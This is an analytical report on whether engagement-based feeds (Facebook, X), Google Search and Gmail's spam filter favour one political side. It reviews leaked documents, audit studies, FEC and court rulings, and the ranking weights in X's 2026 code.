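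The documents show that staff learned of the effect in stages. The 2017 warning raised only a possibility, and it concerned clickbait rather than political parties. Peretti's email in autumn 2018 was a specific complaint from one publisher. After the April 2019 report, the company's researchers had a consistent account from parties in several countries, and its data scientists confirmed part of it that year with their own figures. In April 2020 Zuckerberg, the chief executive, heard the proposed fixes in person. It is therefore reasonable to say that the researchers knew of this unplanned effect from April 2019, and that Zuckerberg knew of it no later than April 2020.

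After that, Facebook foresaw more hostile politics as a side effect. It kept the wider boost because it wanted the interactions, and accepted the hostility that came with them. The documents contain no sign that it wanted the hostility for its own sake. How much blame a company deserves for a side effect it knows about is a separate question. Staff knew that the ranking rewarded division, which is political in a broad sense, but nobody had shown them that it favoured the left or the right.

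Facebook publicly answered a stronger charge than its staff had made. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said a spokesman, Andy Stone. In CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, another representative added that polarisation had grown in the United States for decades before Facebook existed and was falling in some countries where Facebook use had increased. Both points are reasonable, but neither contradicts the internal finding that links drew more traffic when they provoked more negative comments. Zuckerberg also called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook deliberately promoted anger for profit, because advertisers dislike appearing beside it. That fairly answers an accusation of intent, but staff had accused the company of tolerating a side effect.

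In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. Meta, Facebook's parent company, largely reversed course in January 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced that Facebook would treat political posts from the people and pages a user follows more like any other content, and rank them by signals such as likes and viewing. Meta would also recommend more political content to people whose behaviour suggested they wanted it, making behaviour once again the main evidence of how much politics somebody wants, though users could ask for less.

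### Whether one side gained

*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) reports that in the first half of 2018, Facebook users shared posts by local Democratic parties in the United States nearly 50% more than posts by local Republican ones. In the first half of 2019, they shared Republican posts 1,684,586 times and Democratic posts 800,659 times, according to UPI (2022), although the Democrats posted more often. The researchers found no such change on Twitter, which makes a general rise in Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation.

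The timing fits the ranking change only loosely. Facebook announced the change in January 2018 and introduced it over the following months, so Democrats were still ahead during much of the rollout. The mid-term elections of November 2018 also fell between the two periods. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022), Kevin Reuning said that nobody could tell what caused the shift without access to the algorithm. He and his colleagues said the ranking may have had an effect, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

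At the time, Republicans believed the change was hurting them. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, said that "healthy" was a cover for reducing the spread of conservative videos. The conservative site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, while BuzzFeed lost 13% and ABC News 12%. But Topix, a site known for local forums, lost 53%, so a large loss does not by itself suggest a political motive. Parscale also dated the decline in political videos to mid-2017, before the change.

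Mainstream parties in Europe told Facebook that its ranking helped radical parties, and employees argued about what to do if that was true. One wrote that he was not comfortable deciding that some parties deserved less distribution because of their place on the political spectrum, since all of them were legal. Another agreed but thought the company should question which kinds of messages its choices amplified. Declining to judge parties left the existing ranking weights in place, along with any advantage they gave to parties that are good at provoking people.

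During the 2020 election, the experiment by Guess and colleagues that found no effect on attitudes also recorded what people saw in a later version of the feed. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Facebook's ranked feed contained less political content than a chronological one, but also less moderate content and more from sources that shared the user's politics. Edelson, who was not involved, called this strong evidence that the ranking was "biased towards the extremes". A tilt away from the centre could help whichever party has more supporters at the extremes.

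### Asking Twitter users what they wanted

The leaked documents show that staff doubted engagement as a proxy, but not how much a feed ranked by engagement differs from the one its users would choose. Smitha Milli and five colleagues measured this difference on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, using the same 806 people whose feeds showed how much the ranking amplified Musk.

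The researchers showed each person their top ten ranked tweets and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed, all in random order. For every tweet, participants said which emotions the author was expressing, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also placed it between far left and far right, judged whether the author was hostile to the other side, and said how they now felt about each side. GPT-4, a language model, repeated the judgements about the tweets themselves, with similar results.

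The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
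| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The percentages are less dramatic than the largest of these figures. About 62% of political tweets in the ranked feeds expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feeds, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%. Most of the anger and hostility was therefore already present in tweets from accounts that people had chosen to follow.

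The last two rows of the table matter most for understanding what engagement measures. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed, yet the users in the table said they liked its tweets only slightly more overall, and its political tweets less. Economists usually trust *revealed preferences*, which they infer from behaviour, more than *stated preferences*, which people report. On Twitter, the two differed most for political tweets.

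The main effects appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning users. The researchers defined partisanship as distance from the centre, so a far-left tweet and a far-right tweet counted equally. Their results therefore show that ranking by engagement made feeds more partisan and more hostile, but they don't show that it favoured either side.

Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by what people said they wanted. They scored the roughly 20 tweets each user rated 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. These feeds were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common as before. If anything, Twitter's ranking had shown people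 more tweets from the other side than the chronological feed did (16% of political tweets, compared with 11%).

This result weakens the case for solving the problem by asking users what they want, because people seem to dislike hostility mainly when it is aimed at them. The experiment may exaggerate the difficulty, though. Users had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them selected by an engagement ranking, so they had little chance to pick a civil post from a political opponent. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more posts from their own side. But this method requires someone other than the user to decide that hostility should break the tie.

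Stated preferences are not always more honest either, since people may tell a researcher that they want serious news because it sounds better. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this problem by asking young Americans to put together a feed for an invented person rather than themselves. The feeds were of higher quality than one designed to maximise engagement, and participants found them more satisfying. But the study had only 20 participants and excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated wishes, so it can't show how common the gap is.

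*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* offers better evidence that the answers mean something, because it reports what happened after people followed them. In its experiments, recommendations based on what people actually wanted were more tempting and more enjoyable. Recommendations based on what they ideally wanted left them feeling that their time was better spent, and made them more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company that judged a ranking by a week of clicks would choose recommendations based on actual wants, and might lose customers over a year.

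### The values of 715 X users

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with the values that people say guide their lives, which are more stable than a wish to see certain posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Each person filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A browser extension collected their feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed.

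The researchers looked only at posts from accounts that the user followed, and asked which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked feed. The ranking raised posts that expressed rule-following, tradition and the security of society, and lowered posts about caring, dependability and concern for everyone. They then compared the order of the values in the ranking with their order in each person's questionnaire, using Spearman's rank correlation:

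ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the gap between a value's two positions, n is the number of values, and Σ is the sum over all values, so Σd² is the total of the squared gaps. Suppose a user ranks caring first, tradition second and achievement third, while the feed ranks tradition first, caring second and achievement third. The gaps are 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and a value near 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

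| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that the ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Posts that users liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts that users reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts that users replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. The posts X selected from those accounts matched less well, with an average correlation of −0.150. For Democrats, the ranking tended to favour values they put low on their lists. For Republicans, it was nearly unrelated to their values in the main study and very slightly in line with them in the preregistered replication. The gap between the parties was statistically significant in both studies, though even the Democratic correlation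 was weak.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set the values by which software reordered their feeds. The new order was unrelated to the one that engagement ranking had given them. An unrelated order is a milder failing than a reversed one, but both results are evidence against the idea that a feed ranked by engagement reflects what its users care about.

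### How a hostile reply turns into a recommendation

When a Democrat replies to a Republican senator's post to call it a disgrace, X's software records a reply and predicts more replies to similar posts. In 2023 a reply weighed up to 27 times as much as a like, according to Epstein and colleagues. At that weight, a 1% chance of an angry reply adds as much to a post's score as a 27% chance of a like. The user then sees more such posts and has more chances to object, which strengthens the prediction. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, said in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms misread both approval and anger as a desire for more of the same.

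This misreading can affect the parties differently even if the ranking system has no rule about party. If Democrats more often reply to posts they object to, while Republicans more often reply to posts they like, the same reply weight will show Democrats more posts they dislike. This is similar to the invented feed in which one camp's attacks drew more replies, except that here the difference is in the readers' habits. The last row of the table is consistent with this explanation, because the values in posts that Democrats replied to were slightly opposed to their own.

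The row rests on very little data, however. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies with usable labels, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which suggests about 65 replies in total, divided between the two parties. Likes and reposts made up most of the engagement, and they were in line with people's values in both parties, so Stanford HAI's article overstates the finding when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

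The gap could also have arisen without any hostile replies. Across X, the posts that attracted the most likes, reposts and replies expressed values closer to those of Republicans. A ranking that favours popular posts would raise them in everyone's feed, and the result would suit Republicans better. Ziv Epstein, the first author, told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that there might be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats might respond differently to posts they dislike, but that he did not want to speculate. The paper calls for a causal test.

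The correlations also can't exclude a deliberate boost. The researchers collected the feeds in the last weeks of the 2024 campaign, when Musk was supporting Trump. A hidden rule that raised conservative posts would have produced much the same gap between Democrats and Republicans as angry replies or popular right-wing posts would.

A recent change at X could help separate these explanations. Nikita Bier, the former head of product, said the company knew that angry replies brought people more ragebait. He added in August 2026 that X had begun to multiply the predicted chance of a reply by 15 when the post came from a friend. He said this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, though nobody outside X has confirmed the figure. If replies to strangers caused the gap between the parties, a repeat of the study should now find a much smaller gap. If the gap is as wide as before, the more likely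 cause would be the popularity of right-leaning posts or a rule that favours them.

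## Google Search and Gmail, accused of a leftward tilt

Facebook and X rank posts largely by predicted engagement. Google Search also has to estimate which pages are trustworthy, and Gmail has to predict which messages people don't want. Republicans accuse both products of favouring the left. The evidence of a tilt is stronger for Gmail, where researchers measured a very large gap in how it filtered the two parties' emails in 2020, but no court or agency has found that Google intended it.

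### The complaint about Search

In August 2018 Donald Trump tweeted that Google had "rigged" its results for "Trump News", because nearly all of them came from media he considered left-wing. He was repeating a count by the conservative site PJ Media. That count, like Senator Blackburn's later count of Apple News articles, could show a tilt but not what caused it or how good the articles were.

In experiments published in 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson found that biased search rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided people by 20% or more. They slanted the results themselves, so the experiments show the effect a slant could have but are not evidence that Google's results are slanted.

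Google's ranking software combines relevance to the query with signals of quality, such as links from other sites. Google also hires contractors, called search-quality raters, to score samples of results. They use a published handbook to judge how well a page meets the searcher's need and how far the page and its publisher deserve trust. Raters can't change a page's ranking, but Google uses their combined scores to judge whether a proposed change to its software improves the results.

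A rater who dislikes a conservative website therefore cannot demote it. But if raters as a group trusted conservative sites less, changes that lowered those sites would tend to score better in Google's tests, and Google would be more likely to adopt them. Twitter's party labels could have influenced its ranking in a similarly indirect way, by affecting which changes the company launched.

Suppose a search finds 20 equally relevant articles, ten from left-leaning outlets and ten from right-leaning ones, and the first page has room for ten. The software shows the ten whose publishers have the highest trust scores, and seven of those are from left-leaning outlets. The first page tilts left, 70 to 30, although the software has no data on the outlets' politics.

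Whether this is bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense depends on whether the scores are fair. If the excluded outlets get their facts wrong five times as often as the others, the scores help searchers find what they want, and giving the two sides equal space would show people more false stories. If the excluded right-leaning outlets are as accurate as the left-leaning ones on the first page, the scores are unfair, even if nobody intended that. Accuracy is hard to measure in a way both sides accept, because conservatives who distrust Google often distrust fact-checkers and prize juries too.

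### Comparing search results with a benchmark

In *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* (2019), *The Economist* predicted each news site's share of Google's results from the site's reach, output and accuracy, then compared the prediction with the actual share. If Google favoured the left, left-wing sites should have appeared more often than predicted, but they did not do so systematically. This is a much better test than counting outlets, but its accuracy measure relied partly on fact-checkers. If they were unfair to the right, the predictions for right-wing sites would be too low, and a biased ranking could pass the test.

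Another approach is to compare what Google shows people with what they choose. For *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (*Nature*, 2023), Robertson and a different group of colleagues used browser extensions to record what volunteers saw and clicked around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The news people chose, both on Google and elsewhere, matched their own politics more closely than the results Google showed them, and came more often from unreliable sources.

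That weakens the claim that Google pushes people towards partisan news. It doesn't settle Trump's complaint, because everyone's results could lean slightly left while people on both sides still clicked on links that matched their views. The comparison also doesn't account for people with different politics possibly typing different queries.

Audits that classify only outlets can miss some of what people read. Google shows a short extract beneath each link, and Hu and colleagues reported in *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets* (2019) that these extracts consistently amplified political bias. A search page could therefore list a balanced mix of outlets and still seem more partisan than the articles it links to.

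### Campaign mail in the 2020 election

Judging the quality of campaign email is slightly easier, because researchers can sign up for it and see whether it lands in the inbox or the spam folder. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues opened 102 accounts, 34 each at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They subscribed the accounts to both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates, and analysed 318,108 emails from July to November 2020. The invented account holders varied in age, gender and apparent ethnicity, none of which made a difference.

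The researchers left 22 accounts at each service untouched. They divided the other 12 into three groups of four and repeatedly performed one action in each group: reading everything, moving all inbox mail to the spam folder, or moving all spam to the inbox. The table gives the average share of campaign mail that the filters marked as spam.

| Service and treatment | Mail from the left | Mail from the right |
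|---|---|---|
| Gmail, untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Outlook, untouched | 95.8% | 75.4% |
| Gmail, after moving inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Gmail, after moving spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.34% |

For Yahoo, the paper gives only the difference, a spam share 14.2 percentage points higher for the left than for the right. Both Outlook and Yahoo therefore favoured the right, though by much less than Gmail favoured the left. Outlook hid most campaign mail from both sides, and it hid a larger share of the left's mail than Gmail did of the right's.

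Reading the mail hardly changed anything. Moving it did, at least on Gmail. Iqbal and colleagues measured the change with a bias index:

Bias index = gap between left and right after the action ÷ gap in the untouched accounts

Gmail's gap was 59.4 points before the researchers moved any mail. It fell to 29.7 points after they moved all inbox mail to spam, an index of 0.5, and to 5.34 points after they moved all spam to the inbox, an index of about 0.09. Part of this improvement is arithmetic, because a filter that puts nearly everything in one folder leaves little room for a gap. Still, a Gmail user who moved Republican mail out of spam would soon get nearly all of it in the inbox. Doing the same in Outlook and Yahoo had little effect.

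Few people do this, though, since few open their spam folders. Most subscribers would probably get whatever the filter chose for them by default.

### Did the sender's party matter?

Republican and Democratic emails might differ in length, topic or the number of capital letters, and a filter could react to those differences. To check, Iqbal and colleagues used propensity-score matching. For Gmail, they estimated each email's probability of coming from the right, given its measured features:

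Propensity score = P(email is from the right | its features)

They then paired Republican and Democratic emails that had nearly the same score. If both emails in a pair score 0.6, their features are about equally typical of Republican mail. Across many such pairs, the two groups should have similar features, so any remaining gap must come from something else. The researchers matched the emails once on ten features, such as length, links, images and capital letters, and six more times on the words associated with different topics. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points every time.

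Iqbal and colleagues concluded that the sender's party appears to play some role. The matching supports only the narrower conclusion that the style and subject of the emails don't explain most of the gap. The matching could not account for how other people had treated each campaign's mail, or for the senders' technical reputation. Replying to a Republican complaint based on the study, Google (2022) said its filter uses the sender's internet addresses and domains, whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and users' reports. The two parties' campaigns also relied partly on different mailing companies. Iqbal and colleagues thought it very unlikely that filters would penalise such large companies, but did not test this.

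Google's objection that a few accounts can't represent 1.5 billion users is less persuasive. The filter behaved consistently across all 22 untouched accounts, so more accounts of the same kind would probably have produced similar results. A better objection is that these accounts had no history, whereas a real supporter may have added the campaign to their contacts or moved its mail to the inbox.

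### How users' reports could produce the gap

A spam filter can turn a small difference in complaints into a large difference in delivery. Suppose, hypothetically, that a filter sends a campaign's emails to spam if more than 30 in 10,000 recipients report them. If ten Democratic campaigns each get 28 reports per 10,000 and ten Republican campaigns each get 32, every Democratic email reaches the inbox and every Republican email goes to spam, though the complaint rates differ by only four people in 10,000. Real filters combine many signals and are less abrupt, but a 59-point gap in delivery does not require a similarly large difference in how people behave.

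Google says that people report mail as spam because they don't remember subscribing, get too much of it, or are clearing out a crowded inbox. A campaign that buys lists of addresses or writes every day could attract more reports whatever its politics. The law professor Eric Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, thinks it possible and perhaps likely that Republican emails looked more like spam. The matching study makes this less convincing if he means their wording and layout, but it remains plausible if he means how the campaigns sent them.

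In weeks when one side sent more mail, Gmail marked a larger share of that side's mail as spam. The correlation was almost identical for the left (0.45) and the right (0.44), which suggests that the filter responds to high volume regardless of who sends it. But volume alone can't explain why the share of the right's mail marked as spam rose towards election day while the left's share stayed below 15%.

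The process can also reinforce itself, because once a campaign's mail goes to spam, few recipients see it and so few can mark it as wanted. A campaign's domain or mailing company could also be one of Johnson's proxy attributes, letting the filter distinguish the parties' mail without any record of party.

Iqbal and colleagues suggested that the filters may have learned from some voters' reports and then treated other voters' mail the same way. Their experiment supports only part of this explanation. It shows that Gmail learns quickly from an account's owner, but the owners of the untouched accounts had reported nothing, so the gap in those accounts must have come from other users' reports or from something else. A deliberate rule against Republicans could also have produced the gap. But such a rule would be surprisingly weak if users could nearly cancel it by moving their mail, and the researchers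 said they had "no reason to believe" that the companies had created the biases deliberately.

### What the election commission had to decide

In April 2022 three Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that Gmail's filter amounted to an illegal gift to Joe Biden and other Democrats. American corporations may not contribute to federal candidates, and the law counts a free service as a contribution if its purpose is to influence a federal election. The commission therefore had to consider Google's purpose, not just which party had benefited.

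*MUR 7991* (2023), the FEC's file on the case, says the commissioners found "no reason to believe" that Google had made such a contribution. They considered it credible that Google filtered mail in a politically neutral way and for commercial reasons, since people want an inbox without spam. A service run for genuine commercial reasons is not a contribution, even if a candidate benefits from it. Google's reply says the commission had reached the same conclusion about features of Search and YouTube in two earlier cases.

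The commission closed the case without a full investigation, so it never examined the filter or measured the gap for itself. It found that the study and the complaint were not enough to suggest an electoral purpose, but it did not determine whether the parties' emails had an equal chance of reaching the inbox.

### The lawsuit and the question of good faith

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022 over its own emails, which the study had not covered. The RNC said that from December 2021, nearly all its emails went to spam for a few days at the end of each month, when its fundraising usually did best. Google offered several explanations, including user complaints, a faulty authentication setting and reports that built up over the month. The RNC said its contractors had checked and ruled out these explanations.

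The first ruling in *Republican National Committee v. Google, Inc.* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, depended largely on the question of Google's good faith. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services that block, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. Because he did not yet have to establish what Google had done, Judge Daniel Calabretta assumed that the RNC's factual claims were true and asked whether they made bad faith a plausible explanation. He called it a close case but decided that they did not.

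The RNC's own test damaged its argument. The RNC sent two versions of an email with the same sender and text but different links to its donation page. One version reached inboxes at a normal rate, but nearly all copies of the other went to spam. A filter that blocked emails for being Republican should have stopped both. The RNC's lawyer conceded in court that the test did not suggest filtering by sender or political content.

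Calabretta also pointed out that Google had spent nearly a year discussing the problem with the RNC, and that its advice had improved the delivery of the RNC's mail overall. He thought users' reports were a more plausible cause of the gap in the 2020 study. That is a sensible reading, though it goes slightly further than the experiment does, for the reason given above. His point that all three companies' filters had leaned one way or the other was better supported. If any lean proved bad faith, hardly any provider could run a filter without being guilty of it, and the RNC had not said how much lean was too much.

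The RNC tried again with new claims. It said the monthly diversions had stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more mail before the November election. It also said Google's own data showed that the RNC's complaint rate was within the recommended limits. In July 2024 Calabretta changed his mind about good faith. Goldman, in *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection*, quotes him as finding the accusation "sufficiently plausible at this early stage" because of the timing and the lack of a clear reason for the diversions.

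The timing deserves some weight, but a lawsuit would also give a company reason to fix a technical fault it had neglected. Goldman complains that the ruling lets spammers overcome the legal protection with an unproven theory. Calabretta still dismissed the case, this time without leave to amend, because the RNC could not identify a law that Google had broken. He called the allegations "certainly concerning" and said lawmakers should address them.

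In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) upheld the dismissal without discussing section 230 or whether Google had acted in good faith. The RNC was not a Gmail customer, so it lacked the relationship with Google that several of its claims required. The judges also worried that making Google liable to senders would discourage useful spam filtering. They refused to order Google to change its behaviour because the RNC itself said that the problem had stopped in October 2022. That sudden stop had also been the RNC's best evidence of bad faith.

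After more than three years of litigation, no court had decided why the RNC's emails went to spam. One ruling found the accusation of bad faith implausible on the facts alleged, and the next found it plausible after the RNC alleged more facts, but neither decided whether it was true.

### The trade commission's letter

On 28 August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "may be engaging in unfair or deceptive acts or practices" (Ferguson, 2025, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*). Ferguson relied on public comments, the lawsuit, and press reports that Gmail had flagged Republican fundraising emails as dangerous while letting similar Democratic ones through.

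The letter sets out two legal tests. A practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. As Ferguson states them, neither test requires proof of a political motive, so the FTC could in principle act against an accidental tilt. But it would have to show harm to people who use Gmail. Calabretta, applying a California law in 2024, doubted that there was such harm, since users could still find the messages in their spam folders.

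Ferguson says in his letter that conduct inconsistent with the law could lead to an investigation, but he makes no finding against Google, which denied the allegation. In a footnote he argues that the political preferences of Google's staff make the reports more believable, and cites a leaked video of executives reacting unhappily to Trump's election in 2016. NewsBusters made the same inference about Twitter's staff. The video may show what some executives thought of Trump, but it doesn't show who set up a spam filter, or why.

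### A blocklist that caught one party's links

The press reports concerned WinRed, the platform that Republican campaigns use to collect donations. Barrabi's *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (2026) reports that a Republican consulting firm told Google on 30 June 2025 that Gmail was marking emails with WinRed links as spam. On 15 September Google stopped using an outside blocklist that had wrongly flagged them. Blaze Media's *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (2026) identifies the list as the Spam URI Real-time Blocklist and says delivery to inboxes then returned to normal.

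Blocklists of this kind record web addresses that have appeared in unwanted mail. Democrats mostly collect donations through another platform, ActBlue, so listing WinRed would affect Republicans almost exclusively, even though the filter only checks links. The RNC's 2022 test had also pointed to links as the cause, but there is no evidence that the same list was responsible.

This is the best evidence of a design cause in the Gmail dispute, because the problem disappeared when Google removed the list. It is poor evidence that Google's engineers built their politics into Gmail, since the list came from outside the company. But Google chose to use the list and kept it for 11 weeks after the warning. Showing intent would require knowing what staff understood during those weeks and why they waited.

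In a study published in July 2026, Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, researchers at the universities of Iowa and Alabama, estimated that first-time donations through WinRed fell 75% below normal among Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo users from 30 June to 15 September 2025. Between February and April, such donations had fallen 83% among Outlook users alone. Blaze Media blames Gmail for both periods, which does not fit Barrabi's account of the study. Google's politics are also a less likely explanation because three competing companies were involved.

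The researchers estimated the total loss at 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million, or about $823 each. That seems high for a first gift made through an email, so the total probably depends heavily on how they valued a new donor. Google disputes their method. Even Blaze Media, which sympathises with the Republicans, says the study does not establish political bias as the cause.

Google has since given campaigns a way around the filter. Engadget's *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter* reports that political committees can join a programme, due to start on 8 September 2026, if they use a verified domain and recipients mark less than 0.3% of their messages as spam. Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, notes that Google announced it quietly, in a post on its help pages. The limit is the same for both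 parties, but it will be harder to meet for a party whose emails are reported more often. If one party's emails typically draw two spam reports per 1,000 and the other's draw four, only the first party's campaigns will qualify.

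## X's 2026 ranking model and what its engineers still set

Google got Republican fundraising emails back into inboxes by dropping one blocklist. X's feed now has fewer separate parts that could be removed to similar effect, because a single trained model does most of the ranking. PPC Land reported that Elon Musk promised in January 2026 to republish the code every four weeks. But X's notes list no update between the first release and May, and the company did not release the weights until August.

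X wrote in those notes that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Its engineers still set dozens of numbers by hand that affect what the feed favours, and some could help one party more than another.

### One model in place of hundreds of features

A hand-engineered feature is a quantity that an engineer chooses to calculate for the model, such as how often a user has liked a certain author in the past month. A heuristic is a rule of thumb written into the software. According to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, different teams had built up Twitter's older system over a decade, and it had hundreds of hand-engineered features.

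X calls the replacement Phoenix. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. While a chatbot's transformer predicts the next word from a sequence of words, Phoenix predicts what a user will do with a new post from the sequence of their past actions, such as likes, replies and shares. In training, the network learns which earlier actions help with which predictions. For example, someone's replies to football posts may help a lot in predicting how they will respond to another football post, but hardly at all in predicting how they will respond to a recipe.

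Phoenix also searches for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It takes the list of numbers that represents the user and the list that represents each post, multiplies them number by number, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals.

When Phoenix predicts how a user will respond to a post, it can use the user's history but not the other posts competing for the same feed. X designed it this way so that a post's score would not depend on which other posts were in the batch. As a result, the model can't balance a feed by party, for example by favoring a post from one party because the feed already has nine from the other. Any such balancing would have to happen in a later step.

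### Political taste without a political input

Suppose training gives each user and each post two numbers. A user who often likes posts by Democratic politicians gets (0.9, 0.2), a liberal columnist's post gets (0.8, 0.1), and a conservative columnist's post gets (−0.7, 0.3).

Liberal post: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Conservative post: 0.9 × (−0.7) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.57

The search returns the liberal post, although nobody told the software who is a Democrat. People who like one liberal account tend to like others, so giving those accounts similar numbers made the predictions more accurate, and the first number came to separate the parties. The second number might separate sport from cooking. X has published a small version of Phoenix that uses 256 numbers. Nobody has to label any of them as political, and political leaning could affect many of them slightly, which would make it hard to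 find.

The ranking part can learn the same thing from a user's history. In principle it doesn't need the text of a post, as long as the records show whose posts the user liked and whose the user argued with.

This matching favours the left or the right only if one side's posts attract more of the actions that carry high weights. A comment published by the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in January argued that populist and right-wing accounts on X already get a disproportionate share of reactions through insults and anger, so Musk "no longer needs to instruct his programmers" to write in his worldview. The mechanism is plausible and fits the finding that the most popular posts on X in autumn 2024 expressed values closer to those of Republicans. But the studies of X's tilt used data from before the January release, so they can't show whether the new model favours either party.

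### One score with the August weights

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the August code by someone who went through the repository with the help of AI, gives a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. Social Media Today gives the same figures from a reading by Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson. Both accounts are second-hand, but their agreement makes a simple misreading unlikely. X can change the weights at any time.

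Suppose Phoenix predicts that a user has a 5% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. Leaving out all other actions, the score is:

0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.0516

If the user doesn't follow the author, X multiplies the score by 0.75, which gives 0.0387. If the two follow each other and the post is an original one, not a reply or repost, X adds 15 to the reply weight:

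0.5 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.2016

A friend's post therefore scores nearly four times as much as the same post by someone who doesn't follow the user back. The bonus adds little to the score of a friend's post that the user is unlikely to reply to.

The weights multiply the predicted chances of one viewer's actions, not the number of likes and reports a post has received. It is therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes, as some people did. Reports are so rare that they need a very large weight to affect the score.

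Even so, the report weight makes the score very sensitive to small changes in the predicted chance of a report. In the example, the like and reply terms add up to 0.075, and a predicted report chance of about 3.2 in 10,000 would cancel them. If Phoenix estimated the chance at 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the score would fall by about 90%. If one party's supporters reported their opponents' posts more readily than the other party's supporters did, the model could learn this and show the first group fewer opposing posts, even if no one at X had thought about party.

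X also predicts how many seconds a user will spend on a post, and gives each second a weight of 0.004. If the software uses plain seconds, a predicted ten seconds adds 0.04 to the post's score, more than the 5% chance of a like adds. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, Narayanan was glad that Twitter's formula apparently didn't include such predictions, because people can't help staring at trashy posts they would never share.

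### What people at X still set

Phoenix makes the predictions, but engineers choose most of the settings around them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists the settings below, except those X has kept private.

| What people decide | Setting in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which actions to predict | About 60 predictions, including likes, reports and viewing time |
| Weights | From 20 for copying a post's link to −234 for a report |
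| Discount for strangers | × 0.75, also for replies and reposts by followed accounts |
| Repeated authors | Second post keeps 62.5% of its score, third 43.75%, none less than 25% |
| Small accounts | One little-seen post, by an author with under 1,000 followers, can rise to about 15th place |
| Variety | A setting of 0.65 balances high scores against similarity between posts |
| Filters | 26 additional checks on posts by authors the user doesn't follow |
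| Training data | Private |
| Release | Staff can test a change, launch it or leave it switched off |

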